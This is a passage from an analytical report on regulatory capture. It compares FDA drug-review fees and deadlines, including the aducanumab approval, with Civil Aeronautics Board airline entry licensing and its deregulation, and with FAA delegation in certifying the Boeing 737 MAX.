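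The industry's influence comes instead from the need to renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives negotiate the deadlines and other commitments, and Congress has "generally accepted unchanged" their agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress failed to renew the law by September 2027, the agency would lose most of its drug-review budget. FDA minutes of the latest talks show that employees of Pfizer, Amgen and Bayer helped settle the wording of individual sentences with officials. Consumer groups were consulted separately. At a meeting in April 2026, they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA (2026).

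Companies can change a proposal substantially in these talks. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people overseas, in line with President Trump's "America First" policy. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that by April the industry appeared to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million discount for companies that ran such trials in the United States. The companies resisted political control through the same negotiation that critics regard as a channel for capture.

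### What happened to review times

Reviews became much faster. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared the FDA with its European and Canadian counterparts for 2001 to 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 at Health Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached the American market first.

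The gap later widened. For 2011 to 2015, Downing, Zhang and Ross (2017) found median review times of 306 days at the FDA and 383 in Europe. For new cancer drugs approved in both places from 2010 to 2019, Lythgoe and colleagues (2022) found medians of 200 and 426 days. The FDA approved 95% of those drugs first, partly because companies often apply first in the United States, where prices are higher. Late applications in Europe cannot explain the difference in review times, because each review is timed from its own application.

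User fees may have sped up drug reviews mainly by paying for more FDA staff. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) studied approvals from the 1970s to 2000 and found that reviews sped up as the FDA gained staff, whether taxes or fees paid the salaries. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the speedup by funding staff through taxes, without giving companies a role in negotiations.

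### Whether faster approval did more good than harm

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both of the regulator's errors in the same units. They estimated how much earlier the fee law had brought drugs to market, then used sales data to value the extra time. By their estimate, companies gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, for a total of $14–31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that total equals 140,000 to 310,000 years.

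To estimate the harm, they counted the drugs that companies had submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, these drugs caused the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life. On these figures, the law's benefits far exceed its harm. But the life-years gained were converted from dollar values, so they share the weakness of Peltzman's study, which also treated sales as a measure of medical value. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that injured people and stayed on the market with a stronger warning.

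The deadlines themselves may also have worsened decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. In the figures first published, drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

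FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but maintained that the link with later safety problems held. He and three other colleagues published a longer study in 2012 that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study could assign drugs to deadlines at random. Officials take longest over the drugs they have doubts about, so some of the late approvals would probably have caused problems under any timetable.

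The overall withdrawal rate suggests a smaller effect. By the Government Accountability Office's count, companies withdrew about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law, and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. But the early law restricted the fees to work done before approval, so the FDA could use them to hire people to approve drugs faster, but not to monitor the drugs' safety afterward. Congress later let the agency spend fees on that monitoring too.

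### How strict should the threshold be?

Review deadlines aside, officials must decide how much evidence to demand, and a single standard for every disease is hard to defend. The usual threshold allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual rule.

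A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Let *A* be the harm of approving a useless drug and *R* the harm of rejecting one that works. If half of all drugs entering the final trial work, as the authors assume, the expected loss is:

½ × *A* × (chance that a useless drug passes) + ½ × *R* × (chance that a working drug fails)

Suppose that 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer reach this trial, that 100 of them work, and that the trial detects 90% of the working drugs at the 2.5% threshold. The FDA would then approve two or three useless drugs and reject ten that work. If it raised the threshold to 25% and kept the same number of patients in each trial, it would approve 25 useless drugs and reject at most one that works. Patients would gain nine or ten more working drugs, along with about 22 more useless ones.

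That exchange is worthwhile if *R* is more than about 2.4 times *A*. A 25% threshold is best only if *R* is about 21 times *A*, which is plausible when patients will soon die without a working drug. The usual 2.5% threshold is best only if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a good one. Using that threshold therefore builds caution into the statistics, on top of any that comes from officials' fear of blame.

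The result depends on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only 20 of the 200 did, the looser threshold would add about 40 useless drugs and two good ones. Companies might also submit weaker drugs once they knew that weaker results could win approval. The calculation also covers only harm to health, leaving out the price of useless drugs, which can be very high.

### Aducanumab

Alzheimer's disease looked like a good case for accepting weaker evidence, because in 2021 no approved drug slowed it. Biogen had stopped two identical Phase III trials of its drug aducanumab in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, the company reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on the placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose did not help in the other trial. About a third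 of patients on that dose developed brain swelling, mostly without symptoms.

FDA officials worked with Biogen on the new analysis and on a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's own statistician disagreed with it. In November 2020 officials asked the advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

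The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, through the accelerated pathway. It relied on the drug's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a surrogate for slower decline. Officials had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid this way, so the committee had never voted on that use. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. Two House committees also investigated, and their staff called the process "rife with irregularities" in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and found that the agency had not properly recorded all its contacts with the company. In January 2025 the inspector general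 reported concerns about three of 24 accelerated approvals examined, including Aduhelm's.

Biogen had already given up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, saying that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. It had sold very little of the drug. European regulators had refused to approve it, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, had limited coverage to patients in clinical trials.

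Of the cases here, aducanumab is the best evidence for capture. FDA officials helped Biogen build its case and then overrode almost everyone whose job was to check it. But they had motives besides helping Biogen, since patient groups had campaigned hard for approval and some officials seem to have believed in the drug. Their belief that removing amyloid could help was plausible. Lecanemab, another drug that removes it, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won regular approval in 2023. The FDA had no trial like that for aducanumab in 2021, but the accelerated pathway let it approve the drug without one. Medicare and the European regulator, which did not depend on the FDA's judgment, did more to limit the consequences than the FDA's own procedures did.

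### Jobs in industry and unfinished trials

FDA reviewers often go on to work for drug companies. *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise the industry. In a 2018 investigation in *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller found that 11 of 16 medical reviewers who had left the agency worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated.

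A reviewer who hopes for a job in industry has a reason to avoid antagonizing drug companies. But few employers outside the industry need someone who can read a drug application, and a company may prefer to hire a reviewer known for being demanding. Neither count compares the decisions of reviewers who left for industry with those of reviewers who stayed, so the figures show that there is an opportunity for capture but little about how often it happens.

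The evidence on unfinished trials is stronger because it concerns work that the FDA required and companies did not deliver. In September 2022 the inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials. Companies have a reason to delay, because they can sell a drug while its trial continues but may lose the product when the trial ends.

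In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because the company contested its removal. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

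*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes how Congress in 2022 let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs whose trials fail. These powers do not cover every drug with uncertain benefits. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a July 2026 study found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for new uses, based on surrogate endpoints. The accelerated pathway's requirement for a confirmatory trial did not apply to them.

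### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA announced in February 2026 that one pivotal trial would become the default, but approvals based on one study were already common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number per drug was one. The new default extends the one-trial standard to drugs whose makers would still have expected to run two. Isakov and colleagues would go further than the June draft guidance by varying the statistical threshold with the severity of the disease.

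Marty Makary, the commissioner who oversaw the change, had launched a more radical experiment in June 2025, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised companies a decision in one to two months. Applicants had to serve one of five national priorities, which included making drugs in the United States and making them affordable. Each voucher covered a single product, and the company could not sell it (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). In November 2025, the FDA granted vouchers for weight-loss drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk on the same day the companies announced price cuts agreed with the White House.

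The vouchers let officials choose which companies to favour, whereas ordinary review deadlines apply to any company whose drug qualifies. They also gave the White House something to offer companies in price negotiations. This is closer to political control than to capture, although the chosen companies benefited. Outside experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the recipients, according to *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*).

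Makary left in May 2026, after the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers. McGovern reported that the agency had awarded no more by mid-November, though the health department said the pilot was continuing. Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, retreated from some policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The one-trial default seems to have survived, since Clinical Supply Leader's column *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* was still advising companies on it in December.

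Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026) reports that in August President Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide, to lead the FDA after staff losses, low morale and fights over drug approvals. The staff losses were uneven. The FDA's accounts show that staff time spent on drug review rose by 3% in the year to September 2025, although it fell slightly at the centre that reviews most drugs.

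The White House withdrew Overton's nomination in November. Diamantas was leaving too, and on 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. AP's *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026) describes her as an adviser to Kennedy. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. Brenner took over weeks before 15 January 2027, the date by which the health secretary must send the next fee agreement to Congress.

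## Airline entry licensing, 1938 to 1978

Airlines asked for the economic entry licensing that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) ran from 1938 to 1978, whereas drug companies fought Kefauver's bill in 1961. The airlines' spokesman urged Congress to pass the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 quickly if it wanted to keep an airline industry. The act created a five-member board, renamed the CAB in 1940, and directed it to promote competition only as far as the "sound development" of air transport required. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, the former board member Elizabeth Bailey traces the policy to a mistaken comparison with railways, where a competitor has to lay a second set of tracks. In aviation, governments provide the costly fixed assets, airports and air traffic control, and an airline can move its aeroplanes to another route.

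The Civil Aeronautics Board decided how many airlines could fly between each pair of cities, and airlines needed its approval for their fares, according to *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. Airlines on the same route therefore charged nearly the same price. But the board could not limit how many flights an airline ran on its approved routes, so airlines competed by offering more flights.

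### How an airline applied for a route

An airline filed an application naming the cities it wanted to serve, and the CAB gave public notice. Anyone with an interest, including the airlines already flying the route, could file a protest. The board then held a hearing unless it dismissed the application.

*Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a Heritage Foundation briefing, describes two tests that an applicant had to pass. The applicant had to be "fit, willing, and able" to run the service and obey the rules, and it had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. A competent newcomer could pass the first test and still fail the second, because the burden of proof lay with the applicant rather than with the airlines that wanted to keep it out. The first test could also keep newcomers out. *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiasts' history from Yesterday's Airlines,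 points out that applicants had to show a proven ability to provide the service, which a new airline could not have.

The Civil Aeronautics Board gave a third airline a certificate to fly between Chicago and Miami after finding that the market was large enough "to support three carriers on an economic basis." Eastern Air Lines challenged the decision in court, and the Second Circuit quoted the finding in *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959). The finding was an estimate of how many airlines could make money and did not concern safety. Investors would otherwise have had to make that estimate at their own risk.

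When two airlines applied for a route that could support only one more, approving one meant rejecting the other, so the board had to hear their applications together. This made cases longer. In the D.C. Circuit's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1955), the board had refused to hear Delta's applications alongside Eastern's because it said they overlapped only slightly and would delay the decision. Established companies could also challenge rules for smaller rivals in court. In *Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1956), Judge Prettyman considered a challenge by the certificated airlines and several railways to an order about airlines without regular schedules.

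Delay favoured existing airlines. The White House's *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975), a bill that Congress did not pass, would have required most decisions within ten months and granted the certificate automatically if the board missed the deadline. Until 1962, new drugs had reached the market by a similar default.

### No new trunk airline in 40 years

Sixteen airlines, known as trunk carriers, flew the main interstate routes when the law took effect, and the board let them keep those routes. GAO counted 11 trunk carriers in 1974, including Pan American. By 1978, according to FindLaw, ten of the original 16 were left, with 90% of the market. Passenger traffic grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974.

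Ascik reports that 79 companies applied for trunk certificates between 1950 and 1977, often offering to serve new routes at lower fares. The CAB granted none of the applications. It did admit 86 new airlines of other kinds, including local carriers that flew subsidised services to small towns and fed passengers to the trunk airlines.

In the early 1970s the board stopped considering new routes. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, wrote in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* that it refused to hear any application for altered route authority for almost six years. Yet many airlines were not using the rights they already had. In 1976, according to CAB statistics, 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets with a certificated airline had no service.

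Cargo carriers had the same problem. Federal Express did not need a CAB certificate as long as it flew aircraft with a payload of no more than 7,500 pounds. In 1975 it asked to fly five larger aircraft, and the board refused. Bailey recalls that the company had to fly several small jets side by side on its busier routes.

### Fares within California and Texas

The CAB regulated only interstate airlines. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) flew within California, and Southwest Airlines began flying within Texas in 1971. State agencies regulated both, in some periods less strictly than the CAB regulated interstate airlines. PSA and Southwest flew large aircraft similar to those of the interstate airlines and competed with them on some routes, so economists could compare the two systems.

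Michael Levine published an early comparison of California airlines with CAB-regulated airlines in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1965, and William Jordan followed with a book in 1970. According to Bailey's account of their work, the California airlines charged about half as much as the regulated ones and were generally profitable. After they entered the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco, traffic there grew much faster than on similar regulated routes.

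Senator Edward Kennedy made the comparison widely known at hearings in early 1975 that Stephen Breyer, a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, helped design. PSA charged $18.75 for the 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while a CAB-regulated airline charged $41.67 for the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington. The two routes carried similar numbers of passengers, and the FAA found no extra cost from the eastern weather. The airlines' trade association could explain only about $6 of the $20–30 gap on most routes.

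PSA put 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60% of them, for about 95 passengers per flight. American Airlines put in 121 seats and filled 55%, for about 67 passengers. With 95 passengers per flight instead of 67, a $41.67 ticket would fall to about $29, and adjusting for the shorter distance would lower it to about $25. The additional passengers therefore explain roughly half of the gap, and about $6 remains after also adjusting for distance.

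GAO extended the comparison to the whole country, building on a 1972 study by the economist Theodore Keeler. It estimated fares by adjusting the trunk airlines' costs for more seats, fuller flights and busier aircraft, then adding a normal return on investment. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22–52% higher than these estimates, and passengers could have saved $1.4–1.8 billion a year. But flights would have been more crowded and, on some routes, less frequent.

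Opponents of reform objected that PSA and Southwest served only busy routes and had no duty to fly to small towns. The first objection does not explain the Boston–Washington fare, because that route was just as busy. The second is stronger, because profits on busy routes might have paid for service to small towns. However, Ascik notes that a certificate required only minimal service and that airlines could abandon stops fairly easily.

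Despite high fares, the trunk airlines earned an average return on equity of only 3% in the early 1970s, according to Kahn. Because they could not compete on price, they added flights to attract passengers. For more than a decade they filled only 50–55% of their seats, so much of what passengers overpaid went toward flying empty ones.

### Capture, or what Congress had ordered?

Bailey thinks the board's refusal to admit new airlines can be interpreted as capture by the established ones. The established airlines and their unions fought to keep the system. In a discussion published by the Cato Institute (1977), Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, called one reform proposal "re-regulation" because even its drafters expected it to require a larger CAB staff and budget.

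But Congress had told the board to limit competition, so the board could protect the trunks by following the law. Its leaders also later turned against the system, and by 1977 the board itself had concluded that economic regulation in its existing form no longer served the public. Sam Peltzman, the critic of the 1962 drug law, was one of two economists whose theories predicted that stable groups such as established firms and unions would gain ever more influence over their regulators. Levine's *Revisionism Revised?* argues that airline deregulation counts against that view, and that bad regulation may be a mistake that a democracy can correct. Congress took 40 years to correct this one, though, and passengers paid for it in the meantime.

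Political control was mostly confined to foreign routes. The president had to approve certificates for overseas and foreign flights because, according to papers in the Ford Presidential Library, Congress thought that the choice of routes and airlines affected foreign policy and defence. The president had no such power over domestic certificates.

### Separating safety from competition

Until 1958 the CAB also wrote the safety rules for airlines. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. It gave safety regulation to a new Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. The CAB kept control of entry, routes and fares.

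An interstate airline now needed permission from both the CAB, which judged whether its service was needed, and the FAA, which judged whether it was safe. The FAA certified aircraft, pilots and mechanics whether or not the CAB regulated the airline. PSA and Southwest, which the CAB did not regulate, therefore had to meet federal safety standards but did not have to show the CAB that their service was needed. The rest of the country adopted this arrangement after 1978.

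Congress deregulated cargo first, in November 1977, by letting existing cargo airlines fly larger aircraft wherever they liked. Federal Express immediately began buying jets seven times the size of its largest plane, and its shipments grew by 38% in 1978, compared with 15% the year before. Kahn's CAB had meanwhile begun to approve discount fares and open routes at underused airports, so that Congress could see the results before it voted on passenger airlines.

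The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 ended the CAB's control of entry by the end of 1981 and of fares about a year later. The board closed at the start of 1985, and most of its remaining duties went to the Department of Transportation. The FAA kept its safety powers.

A new airline still needs two permissions. The Department of Transportation checks that it is fit, willing and able to operate, which requires competent managers, a satisfactory record of obeying the law, and enough money to cover start-up costs and three months of normal operations without revenue. American citizens must also own and control the airline. The FAA separately examines its aircraft, manuals, training and maintenance, and observes test flights, before issuing an operating certificate. Neither agency considers whether a domestic route needs another airline. The old test of public convenience and necessity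 now applies only to international routes.

### Lower fares, then fewer large airlines

New airlines arrived quickly and many soon failed. Of 19 jet airlines that one study counted as products of deregulation, most had gone out of business by 1991. Several older airlines, including Braniff, Eastern and Pan American, also collapsed. But low-cost airlines, led by Southwest, increased their market share from a few percent in 1980 to nearly 30% in 2007.

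The average inflation-adjusted price of flying a mile fell by more than half between 1970 and 2006. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as aircraft improved. Bailey cites a better comparison by Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose, which uses the CAB's old fare formula to estimate what regulated fares would have been in 2005. Actual fares were about 30% lower, which was worth about $28 billion to consumers that year. The true benefit may be larger, because the formula is based on airlines' costs, so any savings that competition forced on them also lower the estimated regulated fare.

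Many small towns lost jet service, but commuter airlines with smaller aircraft often took over, and the federal government subsidized some of the routes. In 60 markets where this happened between 1978 and 1986, weekly departures more than doubled and the average number of stops fell by half.

The threat of competition held down fares less than reformers had expected. In the 1980s and 1990s, passengers paid a premium of roughly 20% at airports where one airline had at least half the traffic. Reformers had thought that even an airline with a route to itself would keep its fares low because a rival could fly in at any time. A disillusioned essay in The American Prospect (1992) noted that deregulators had also not expected airlines to need great size to be efficient. It credited them with only one correct idea, that airline managers knew better than officials what passengers wanted.

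Mergers eventually left the industry more concentrated than it had been under the CAB. In early 1978 the three largest airlines had 46% of the market. By the mid-2010s four airlines carried about 80% of domestic passengers. Ending economic entry licensing did not guarantee a large number of firms. Passengers still gained from lower fares, and Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation" despite the market power of dominant airlines.

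### Competition and accidents

Critics feared that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance and training. Accident rates fell after 1978, but better aircraft had been reducing them for decades, so Nancy Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, tested whether the decline had slowed. She extended the 1955 to 1977 trend in accidents per million departures. Later rates stayed close to it, with no statistically significant change after deregulation. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, though four years were too few to rule out chance. A separate study described by the Cato Institute found no effect of deregulation on major airlines' fatality rates from 1964 to 1986.

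The causes of accidents support the same conclusion. If airlines had cut maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Rose cites a study by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn that compared the established airlines in 1970–78 and 1979–85. The airlines' total accident rate fell by 54% between the two periods, while the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%.

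The record of the new airlines is less reassuring. Most studies found that they had no more accidents than established airlines, and one found about half as many, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. But their passengers' risk of death from 1979 to 1986 was one in 870,000 flights, compared with one in 7.4 million for all domestic jet passengers. That estimate rests on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines in the study. Still, Rose found that more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, other things being equal, which is some reason to take the difference seriously.

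Financial pressure may matter too. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 with a model in which:

expected accidents = *D* × e^(*Xβ*)

*D* is the number of departures in thousands, *X* is a list of the airline's characteristics, and *β* is the estimated effect of each. The characteristics included the profit margin from the previous year rather than the current one, because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. An increase in the margin from 5% to 10% of revenue was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal accidents. The association was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest.

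If competition lowers profits, this finding seems to support the critics. Rose replied that it was not an argument for or against deregulation, since any such argument depended on how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had previously spent too much or too little on safety. Kahn's figure of 3% suggests that the CAB had not kept profits high. Rose thought the result was more useful for deciding which airlines the FAA should inspect most closely.

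Deregulation may also have reduced road deaths, because cheaper flights persuaded some people not to drive. One study estimated that this prevented about 1,700 deaths a year. Rose thought the study assumed an implausibly large shift from cars, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of American airline passengers killed in any one of the previous ten years.

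Airline travel later became much safer still. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* counts 46 fatal accidents involving American carriers in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in the ten years to about 2015. Better aircraft and training probably contributed more to this decline than competition did. But the decline contradicts the claim that the CAB had to limit competition to keep passengers safe.

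### When safety rules limit entry

Congress could end the CAB's control over the number of airlines and keep the FAA's power to ground unsafe ones. The rush of new airlines after 1978 suggests that the board, rather than the safety rules, had been keeping most of them out.

A safety test can still restrict entry if it is expensive enough. Suppose the airlines in a market can together earn $100 million a year before paying for safety compliance, and each must spend the same amount on it, whatever its size. If compliance costs each airline $10 million a year, at most ten can break even. If it costs $50 million, at most two can, even though no official has counted competitors or refused anyone a certificate. An AI law with no entry controls could restrict entry in the same way. On a related point, the Mercatus Center argues that the costs of excessive aviation safety rules fall unevenly on different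 types of air service.

The FAA had reduced this burden for commuter airlines by holding them to looser standards than large jet airlines, which put their passengers at greater risk. In 1978 it tightened the commuter rules on pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, deaths per million commuter passengers fell by more than half, mostly because fewer accidents resulted from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather. The stricter rules did not stop commuter airlines from growing, as they expanded during the same years into routes that the jet airlines had left.

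New airlines also avoided one of the largest safety costs in aviation, which was getting an aircraft design approved by the FAA. Manufacturers paid for that approval, and new airlines could buy or lease aircraft with designs that were already approved.

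## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airliner needs three certificates from the FAA. A type certificate covers its design, a production certificate covers its manufacturer, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A factory mistake may affect only one aircraft, unlike a design mistake, which affects every copy. The Boeing 737 MAX had both. A design flaw led to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and in 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX that had left the factory without four bolts.

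### From application to airline service

A new aircraft design must normally meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies for certification. If the design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes extra conditions for it. The manufacturer can show compliance by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Its own pilots fly the prototypes first, and FAA pilots join later for the official tests. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training airline pilots will need. After the FAA issues the type certificate, an airline must still show that its crews and mechanics are ready before it carries passengers in the new aircraft. The FAA estimates that certifying a new design takes five to nine years.

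Test flights cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it. The MAX 10, Boeing's newest version of the MAX, flew just over 2,000 hours in tests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Engineers must therefore calculate the risk from how often each part fails and how pilots are likely to react. They also rate each failure by its effects, because the rules let less serious failures happen more often. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or makes the crew's job harder, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours.

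### Company employees who check for the FAA

The manufacturer's employees do much of this checking under delegation, in which the FAA authorises company staff or private bodies to make compliance findings on its behalf. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts the delegated share of certification work above 90% in many cases. Regulators in other countries delegate too.

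The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a company, who reported to FAA staff. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which let it authorise a company to run a unit of such people. The company chose and managed the unit's members, and the FAA supervised the unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 staff.

The FAA was supposed to keep the new and risky parts of a design for itself and delegate the routine ones. On the 737 MAX, it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. That same month, Boeing surveyed the employees doing this work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

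### New aircraft on old certificates

A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. If the change is significant, the changed parts and anything they affect must meet current rules, while the rest of the aircraft may meet older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception where meeting a current rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth new version approved under that certificate.

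There is a good case for this arrangement. Decades of service reveal faults that tests would not find, and a manufacturer might never fit quieter, more efficient engines if it had to redesign the whole aircraft to do so. But the arrangement also makes old designs cheaper to keep. Suppose a new design would cost $10 billion and earn $6 billion more than an update of the old one. The company will choose the update if it costs less than $4 billion. If exceptions from current rules cut the update's cost from $5 billion to $3 billion, the company will keep the older design because of those exceptions.

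Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 mostly in response to Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that it promised would burn up to 15% less fuel. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that an all-new small aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had chosen new engines instead.

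Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Every visible change to the cockpit made it more likely that the FAA would require that training. Boeing promised Southwest a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if it did. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount on its aircraft alone could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

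In 2012 Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and its predecessor, and the FAA decided that the MAX had to meet current rules unless the agency granted an exception. One of those rules required a modern alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems had been common on new aircraft types since 1982. Boeing argued that the cost and extra training outweighed the safety benefit, and the FAA granted an exception.

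A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The engineer has the better argument about alerts, since a new certificate would have required an alerting system the MAX lacked. It is less clear whether that system would have saved either flight, although some experts think it would have reduced the pilots' confusion.

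### How MCAS became more powerful

The new engines were larger and sat further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise when the wings were already at a steep angle to the oncoming air, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the wings' angle to the air, but MCAS used only one sensor on each flight.

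In its first design, MCAS activated only at a steep angle and a strong g-force, in high-speed manoeuvres that airline passengers almost never experience. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could now activate it soon after take-off. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could move it again seconds later.

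Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the MAX's automated flight-control software, in normal flight as a "major" failure. By March 2019 airlines had 387 MAX aircraft. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the limit for major failures, one per 100,000 hours, would allow about 12 a year across the fleet, while the limit for catastrophic failures would allow one in about 860 years. The lower rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it, and FAA guidance allowed them about four seconds to respond. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

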